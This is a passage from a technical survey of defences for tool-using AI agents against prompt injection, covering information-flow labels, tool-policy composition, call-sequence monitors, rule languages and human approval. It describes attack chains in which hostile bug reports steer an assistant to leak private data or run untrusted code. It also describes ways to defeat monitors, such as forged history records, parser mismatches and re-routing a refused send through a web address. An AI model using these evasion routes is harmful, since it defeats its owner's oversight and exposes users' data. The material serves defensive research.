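Averaged over the four settings, label checks cut the ordinary agent's success rate from 84% to 42%, and hiding values in variables raised it only to 50%. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. The paper also reports that FIDES with o1 was only 6.3% worse than an ordinary agent, but that comparison had the checks switched off, so it measures only the performance lost by using variables.

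As with fixed plans, a better model can't recover all of the loss. The researchers classified about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks as requiring the agent to choose its calls based on what it reads, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file. FIDES blocked most of these tasks, as intended.

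### Combining the policies of tools

FIDES needs a label for every value, and many companies don't have those labels. In July 2026, Microsoft researchers presented the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC) in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*. DSCC starts with labels on the tools. Each tool has a written policy, and before a session begins, DSCC combines the policies of all the requested tools by taking the strictest value of each field.

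| Field | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Security controls, each set to allow, restrict or deny | The strictest setting of each control |
| Classification: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted | The highest |
| Ban on sending data outside | Applies if any tool has it |
| Permitted network zones | Only the zones that every tool permits |
| Maximum session length | The shortest |

DSCC rejects a set of tools if they have no network zone in common. It also rejects any set that includes an outbound tool if the combined policy bans sending data outside or the combined classification is Confidential or higher. The default setting, clearance mode, also requires every tool to be at the highest classification in the set. The alternative, taint mode, drops this requirement and treats everything in the session as having the highest classification.

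Checking tools two at a time can miss conjunctive dependencies, in which every pair is allowed but the full set is not. For example, if three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, every pair shares a zone but no zone suits all three, so DSCC accepts each pair and rejects the trio. The paper says that only zones can cause such a failure, but its other rules can too. In taint mode, DSCC rejects a set that combines an outbound tool, data above Public and a boundary control set to deny. If three tools each contribute a different one of these, every pair passes and the trio fails.

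DSCC classifies each document or record as the agent opens it. The session's classification can rise but never fall. If the agent then attempts a forbidden outbound call, DSCC ends the whole session, whereas FIDES refuses only the call. All three of DSCC's run-time checks test for a ban on outside transmission, and a high classification alone does not trigger them. The owner therefore has to set that ban on each confidential document as well as classify it.

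### What the block rates measure

The researchers applied DSCC to a catalogue of 32 tools, 22 of them modelled on those of a production coding agent. The tools share 16 policies, and the paper's headline figures are rates for combinations of policies. The rates for combinations of tools are lower because tools with the same policy are compatible.

| Combinations blocked | Clearance mode | Taint mode |
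|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools | 90.7% | 47.4% |

The taint-mode figures depend on how the catalogue is arranged. Twelve policies have no outbound flow, and all 66 pairs among them pass. The three pairs among the three Public outbound policies also pass. The email policy is incompatible with every other policy. In total, 69 of the 120 pairs pass and 51 (42.5%) are blocked. The researchers acknowledge that a catalogue with more outbound tools or different classifications would give different figures.

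These rates don't show how much useful work DSCC would stop. In this catalogue, neither mode lets an agent both read a repository file and fetch a web page, which coding agents often need to do. The researchers suggest dividing such work among smaller sets of tools.

The study did not test DSCC on agents performing tasks or under attack. Apart from the catalogue, the paper illustrates the run-time checks with three scenarios. Each combines a database or document reader with an outbound tool, a combination that DSCC's rules would have rejected before the session began. The scenarios give no evidence of how well the whole system works.

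### The seven-tool assistant under DSCC

The table shows DSCC's verdicts on three sets of the assistant's tools, assuming that the tools share a network zone and that the owner has declared read_issue to be a tool that only receives data.

| Tools | Classification | Clearance mode | Taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_file, read_issue | Confidential, Public | Rejects | Accepts |
| read_file, read_issue, send_message | Confidential, Public, Public and outbound | Rejects | Rejects |
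| read_issue, write_file, run_tests | All Internal, none outbound | Accepts | Accepts |

Clearance mode rejects the first set because read_issue has no clearance for Confidential data. Taint mode accepts the first set because the private file's data cannot leave, but rejects the second because send_message could send it out.

DSCC accepts the third set in both modes, even though the set can run a stranger's code. It does so because the classifications match and the remaining data-flow rules apply only to sets with an outbound tool. The run-time checks also cover only outgoing data. DSCC extends Bell and LaPadula's idea of ordered levels, and like those levels, its classifications record how secret data is, not who influenced it.

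Classifying read_issue as Public would avoid this result in clearance mode, but only because the levels would no longer match. That mismatch would also stop the assistant from working, and the natural fix is to put all three tools at the same level, which restores the dangerous chain. An owner who already knows about the chain could also give read_issue and run_tests separate network zones.

Assessing only the new tool when one is added is unsafe. The researchers consider this sufficient because adding a tool can never loosen the combined policy. But adding run_tests to read_issue and write_file can leave that policy unchanged while letting the assistant execute whatever a stranger wrote. DSCC would need an integrity label to detect the difference.

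### The Rule of Two

An owner can apply a coarser restriction without labelling any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrusted input.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

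Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent may have any permitted pair of the properties only if the third is limited. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval.

| Pair | Meta's example | How the example limits the third property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | A person confirms every booking, and the agent opens only addresses returned by trusted sources |
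| A and C | A research agent that fills in web forms | The browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions |
| B and C | A coding agent that changes internal systems | The agent reads only material from approved authors |

The restriction on addresses in the first example would also help with fetch_page, because the assistant could no longer build an address that contains private data.

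An agent can sometimes switch pairs during a session. For example, it could research a problem on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Or it could start a fresh session to clear the context, but untrusted text can still return through a carrier such as a saved file.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, at first approved of the rule because it covers state changes as well as data theft, while his lethal trifecta covers only data theft. He soon added in a correction that Meta's diagram was wrong to mark the combination of A and C as safe, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. He also noted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

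Meta's text offers a partial defence, since its agents with A and C have no access to sensitive systems and may run in a test environment, where a hijacked agent should have no meaningful impact. If a repository that people depend on counts as a sensitive system, an assistant that reads bug reports and changes that repository has all three properties and needs approval. The rule therefore protects against hostile code only if the owner interprets B broadly enough to include such a repository. An owner who counts only private data as B would conclude that read_issue, write_file and run_tests are safe together on a public repository.

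### When labels rise until nothing is allowed

Labels that only become stricter can eventually stop an honest agent from doing its work. This can happen when the model sees every result in full, write_file and run_tests require a trusted context, and messages may go only to people allowed to read everything in the context.

| Event | Context's label | What the assistant can still do |
|---|---|---|
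| Ana asks for a repair | Trusted, public | Everything |
| It reads a private file | Trusted, readable by Ana and Ben | Change files, run tests, and message Ana or Ben |
| It reads the bug report | Untrusted, readable by Ana and Ben | Message Ana or Ben |

After two tool calls, the assistant can no longer make the repair. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studies it in a simulator by varying the number of agents, their connections and each agent's tools. The graph's structure strongly predicted the loss of usefulness, with rank correlations of up to 0.96 in magnitude. But no arrangement could fully prevent the loss, so the paper concludes that systems also need ways to lower labels.

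Designers can still delay label creep by hiding values, as FIDES does, or by having a sub-agent read the data. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the sub-agent returns a sealed result, and the main agent's label becomes stricter only if it opens the result. Unlike the quarantined model in the Dual LLM pattern, this sub-agent can use tools, but it loses access to some of them as its label becomes stricter.

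A system can also try to assign more accurate labels. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work that identifies which messages influenced a reply, then regenerates the reply from only those messages, so that it needs only their labels. *GIF* (2026) works at a finer scale and estimates how strongly each labelled piece of text influenced the output. But if an estimate misses some influence, hostile or private data can pass with a label that is too permissive.

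### Who may lower a label

An attacker who can lower the labels on data can bypass the checks that rely on them. FIDES can therefore allow private data to go to a new recipient only when the decision to send it was made in a trusted context. If Ana asks the assistant to send a private file to a contractor before it has read any untrusted text, the program can reasonably treat the release as intended. If the assistant makes the same call after opening a stranger's bug report, instructions in the report could have caused it.

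Using a model to decide is convenient because it can judge whether a release makes sense. In *GIF*, a language model receives the estimated influences and outputs "allow" or "deny". *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a checker when sensitive records might go to an unknown recipient. The checker receives every record that could have influenced the message, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references that a filter reading only the message would miss.

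These checks bring back some of the uncertainty that labels were meant to remove. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on classifiers to change labels can weaken the security guarantees. *Agent libOS* (2026) therefore lets a classifier block a release or refer it to someone else, but never approve one. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model can point to relevant evidence but can't authorise a release by itself. Under these designs, a deceived model can at worst fail to flag an unsafe release, and the fixed rules still apply.

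Ordinary code can enforce exceptions that a person has defined in advance. *Agent libOS* cites earlier research that classifies such rules by what may be released, who may release it, where and when. For example, Ana might let the assistant send the test log, but no other file, to a contractor's address until the repair is finished. *APPA* (2026) also lets a classifier propose a label for data that has no definite label yet, but the system checks the proposal against a limit set beforehand, so an unreliable classifier can't relabel a secret as public.

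People can handle exceptions that nobody foresaw. The agent in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, which builds on FIDES, can ask the user to endorse a hidden value before opening it. If a trustworthy email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But the endorsement covers the whole email, including any hostile instruction the user overlooked.

To keep such requests rare, this agent also sees the labels and policies when it plans. On AgentDojo with the model o4-mini, it needed an average of 19.2 human interventions across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. The researchers counted interventions in runs without attacks and assumed the user would approve each one, so the results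 don't show how well real people would recognise a dangerous request.

The researchers deliberately left out a similar option for declassifying data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the recipient and the situation. Instead, the user approves each outbound call. In the seven-tool assistant, Ana could be as cautious about integrity by endorsing the finished patch rather than the bug report. She would then trust only the lines she had reviewed, not the rest of the stranger's text.

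## Enforcing rules on call sequences at run time

Labels, budgets and fixed plans all need a monitor, which is code outside the model that checks each proposed call before the program runs it. A monitor can also enforce rules about sequences of calls without labelling every value or planning the run in advance, because it only has to store a few facts about the run so far. Such a monitor is a state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a limited number of states and each call can move it to another.

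### A monitor with four states

The seven-tool assistant's monitor needs two bits of memory to enforce the three-part rule against leaks. One bit records whether the assistant has read untrusted text, and the other records whether it has read private data. The monitor blocks outbound calls only when both bits are set.

| State | read_issue | read_file | fetch_page | send_message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
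| Clean | Allow → Untrusted | Allow → Private | Allow → Untrusted | Allow |
| Untrusted | Allow | Allow → Both | Allow | Allow |
| Private | Allow → Both | Allow | Allow → Both | Allow |
| Both | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

The run_tests tool also sets the private bit, because a test log can contain private code. The bits stay set until the program erases the assistant's context.

Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send a contractor a summary of a private release plan and then look at a new bug report. In a separate run, a hostile bug report contains a request for the deployment settings.

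| Call | Honest run | State afterwards | Attack | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_file opens the release plan | Private | read_issue returns the hostile report | Untrusted |
| 2 | send_message sends the summary | Private | read_file opens the settings | Both |
| 3 | read_issue returns the new report | Both | The monitor refuses send_message | Both |

Both runs try to send private data immediately after read_file. The monitor allows the send in the honest run because no stranger could have influenced the message. The rule blocks all four of the assistant's shortest leak chains, regardless of how the attacker words the report.

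It also blocks the final message of a legitimate bug fix, unless the owner exempts recipients who already have access to everything the assistant has read.

### A further rule for run_tests

The chain read_issue → write_file → run_tests has no outbound call, so the four-state monitor allows it. To stop it, the monitor also has to keep a set T of files that untrusted text may have shaped:

1. If the assistant calls write_file while the untrusted bit is set, the monitor adds the file to T.
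2. If read_file opens a file in T, the monitor sets both bits.
3. The monitor refuses run_tests while T contains any file.
4. A file leaves T only after a maintainer has reviewed the change.

The second rule catches text that a stranger planted in an earlier session. The third covers the whole set because run_tests takes no arguments and might execute any file.

For n files, the monitor now has up to 2ⁿ⁺² states, but storing its current state takes only n + 2 bits, or about 125 bytes for a repository of 1,000 files. The bigger drawback is delay, since almost every fix for a reported bug now has to wait for a review before its first test.

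### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved a limit on what monitors can do. His monitors watch a run step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. They have no information about the run's future or about other runs that could have happened. Let P(σ) mean that run σ obeys the rule. A rule that such a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions:

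- The rule judges each run by itself. A system obeys it exactly when P(σ) holds for every run σ.
- Nothing that happens later can undo a violation. If P(τ) is false for a partial run τ, it is false for every continuation of τ.
- Every violation shows at a definite point. If P(σ) is false, it is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some finite i.

Such rules are called safety properties. Schneider's example, which forbids sending a message after reading a file, needs only two states. The four-state monitor adds one more bit of state.

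A rule that every bug report must eventually get a reply fails the third condition, because a reply could always still come. A deadline of 50 calls makes the rule enforceable, but only by letting the monitor stop the run before it misses the deadline, so the reporter still gets no reply. A deadline of one hour satisfies all three conditions, yet a monitor can't enforce it because the monitor can't stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

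Secrecy in general fails the first condition. Suppose the assistant reads a private setting and then fetches page A of a public website. The visit reveals nothing if the assistant would have fetched page A whatever the setting was, but if a different setting would have led it to fetch page B, the website's owner can work out the setting from the visit. Whether the secret leaked depends on what the assistant would have done in other runs, so a monitor that sees only this run can't detect the leak.

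A monitor can still protect secrets with a stricter rule, such as a ban on all outbound calls after read_file, but this also blocks harmless calls. The four-state monitor allows more calls but may permit leaks that no outsider could have prompted.

### Two languages for writing rules

Developers can write a monitor in ordinary code, but a dedicated language makes the rules easier to review and reuse. Two well-known examples are Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, and AgentSpec, from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*. Suppose Ana wants to approve any message that goes to someone other than herself or Ben. In simplified notation, the rules look like this:

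```
Progent:
forbid send_message when { not (recipient in ["ana", "ben"]) },
    fallback request user inspection
allow send_message when { recipient in ["ana", "ben"] }

AgentSpec:
rule @check_recipient
trigger send_message
check !is_to_maintainer
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so it needs the second rule. AgentSpec allows any call that no rule blocks, so the agent can still call a tool if the owner forgets to write a rule for it.

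The languages also differ in how they handle history. Progent's conditions cover only the arguments of the current call. In AgentSpec, a developer writes is_to_maintainer as a Python function, which can examine the whole run so far. AgentSpec could therefore implement the four-state monitor, but the important logic would be in the Python function instead of the rule.

Progent changes its policy during the run. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as results arrive. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, a proposed policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any expansion needs approval, so an attacker who deceives the model can't silently gain new permissions.

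With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Usefulness stayed about the same on both. But the program approved every expansion automatically in these runs, so the results show how well the model wrote policies and don't test the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the updates needed approval.

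*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on its policies being correct and complete. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only calls the task requires. It would probably allow the assistant's two execution chains, because a repair needs both write_file and run_tests.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 25 kinds of risky task and reported that hand-written rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs. In their detailed results, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run (79%). The higher figure seems to exclude two categories in which the programs did not contain the intended fault. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

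In a test with simulated household robots, AgentSpec's rules stopped every hazardous task, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the rules may be less effective against risks that nobody has described.

Checking AgentSpec's rules took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with average run times of about 10 seconds for the robots and 25 seconds for the coding agent. Progent's policy updates take longer because a model has to write them.

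### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic has standard symbols for "always", "at some earlier time" and similar ideas, so it can express rules about history directly. The four-state rule fits on one line:

□(outbound → ¬(◆untrusted ∧ ◆private))

Here □ means "at every step" and ◆ means "at some earlier step". The formula means that an outbound call must never follow both a read of untrusted text and a read of private data. Rules that depend on earlier events are common, making up 28% of the 607 agent policies in *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces policies through the operating system.

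In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested temporal rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo and STAC. They wrote five general rules, such as one that requires approval before any irreversible action. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of ordinary AgentDojo runs. The recordings contain almost no approvals, so the rules flagged nearly every action of a risky type.

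A rule that used the history more fully was more precise. It flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging all transfers, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of ordinary banking runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The comparison included only 25 ordinary runs. The researchers never ran an agent with the monitor in place, so the results don't show how an agent would react to a refusal.

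An attacker can also falsify the history a monitor relies on. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by making the monitor trust a record only if it answered a lookup the agent had made. The four-state monitor doesn't have this weakness, because it sets its bits according to which tool ran and never interprets the results.

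### Rules that models write

Writing rules by hand is slow, so several systems have a language model write them. The results show that these rules need checking.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the sensitive files named in its examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned a robot from pouring any liquid, even to water a plant. *AIR* (2026) found both kinds of error in rules written by the newer GPT-5. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured errors in ordinary access rules that a model wrote in one attempt.

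| Rules | How often they were wrong |
|---|---|
| AgentSpec rules for code | Missed 12.7% of risky cases |
| AgentSpec rules for household robots | Missed 29.0% of unsafe cases |
| AgentSpec rules for self-driving cars | Failed in 3 of 8 scenarios |
| Access rules that should deny an action | 62.5% had the wrong meaning |
| Access rules that depend on ownership | 60% lacked the ownership condition |
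| Access rules that depend on status | 44% lacked the status condition |

The AgentSpec paper also reports 95.56% for the household robots, describing it in one place as precision and in another as the share of risky cases stopped. The second description conflicts with the recall the paper reports, 70.96%, which is the basis for the table.

These errors are easy to miss because a faulty rule can still be valid code. In *ActPlane*, a model translated all 607 policies into rules that compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. So models can learn the syntax, but a rule that compiles may still forbid nothing. One way to check the meaning is to have a model translate each rule back into plain language and compare it with the original. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this method found 94.6% of 650 deliberately inserted errors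 and wrongly flagged 4.5% of correct rules.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses models to turn company manuals into temporal-logic rules. One model translates the manual, a second writes sample runs and marks which ones comply, and a third resolves disagreements between the first two. When the run-time monitor blocks a call, it also suggests a permitted next step, because agents that receive only a refusal often repeat the call.

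The researchers measured how often agents passed a task in all five attempts. In four settings, MENTOR raised this rate by 3 to 27 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests measured compliance with procedures, not resistance to attack. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the models doesn't prove the rules correct, and weaker models produced worse rules. *AgentLTL* (2026) avoids the translation step by having developers write temporal rules directly in terms of the tools and their arguments.

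### Conditions for enforcement

Even a correct rule fails if the agent can get around the monitor. Schneider warned that a ban on sending works only if the monitor recognises every way to send, including obscure ones. Progent can protect an existing agent by redirecting its traffic, but this mode misses tools built into the agent. The seven-tool assistant's test code can also act without a tool call, so the owner also needs a sandbox or a monitor in the operating system.

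The monitor's state must persist across handoffs and restarts. A sub-agent must start with its parent's bits and return any new ones with its report. Otherwise, the assistant could read a hostile report and then ask a copy with a clean state to send the settings. A restart may clear the two bits only if it also erases the assistant's context and any notes that the program will reload. The set T must last as long as the files it describes, and the assistant must not be able to edit it with write_file.

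A call has to be refused if the monitor crashes, times out or doesn't recognise it. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the rules by making the monitor fail. But this means a fault in the monitor also blocks legitimate calls.

Finally, the program that runs the tool must execute exactly the call that the monitor approved. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, found that the monitor and the program can interpret the same text as different calls, so the system should parse each call only once.

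### Approval of single calls

Many agents ask a person to approve risky calls. A person can recognise an unusual request that no rule anticipated, but the approval prompt often shows only the current call. The prompt for run_tests looks the same whether the assistant has just saved a legitimate patch or an attacker's code. Someone approving the calls that destroyed the document in the STAC example would see three routine requests.

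*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents of agents mishandling files. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports had both problems.

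People also pay less attention as prompts become familiar. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through prompts they had seen before and skipping reviews under time pressure. The study therefore warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among people who review code that agents submit to open-source projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they put less effort into comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. The researchers think habit under a growing workload explains the pattern better than justified trust alone. However, reviewing finished code differs from approving a tool call and usually allows more time.

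Users who approve fewer actions individually may still supervise an agent by interrupting it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can stop a mistake that unfolds over many steps, but it can't stop a message that the agent has already sent.

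Using a model instead of a person to review an agent's actions reduces the number of prompts, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated reviewers missed some actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

A monitor can reduce prompts by asking for approval only for calls it would otherwise refuse. In the eight-call bug repair, Ana would get three prompts instead of eight: one before each test run and one before the final message. The prompts could also show her the chain, including the stranger's report, the changed lines and the private files the assistant has read.

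The monitor also has to record Ana's refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies a request. If Ana refuses to let the assistant send the settings with send_message, it may try to include them in a web address that it passes to fetch_page. Ana may not recognize this as the same request if the prompt shows only a long web address. Her refusal should therefore apply to every outbound tool until she changes it.
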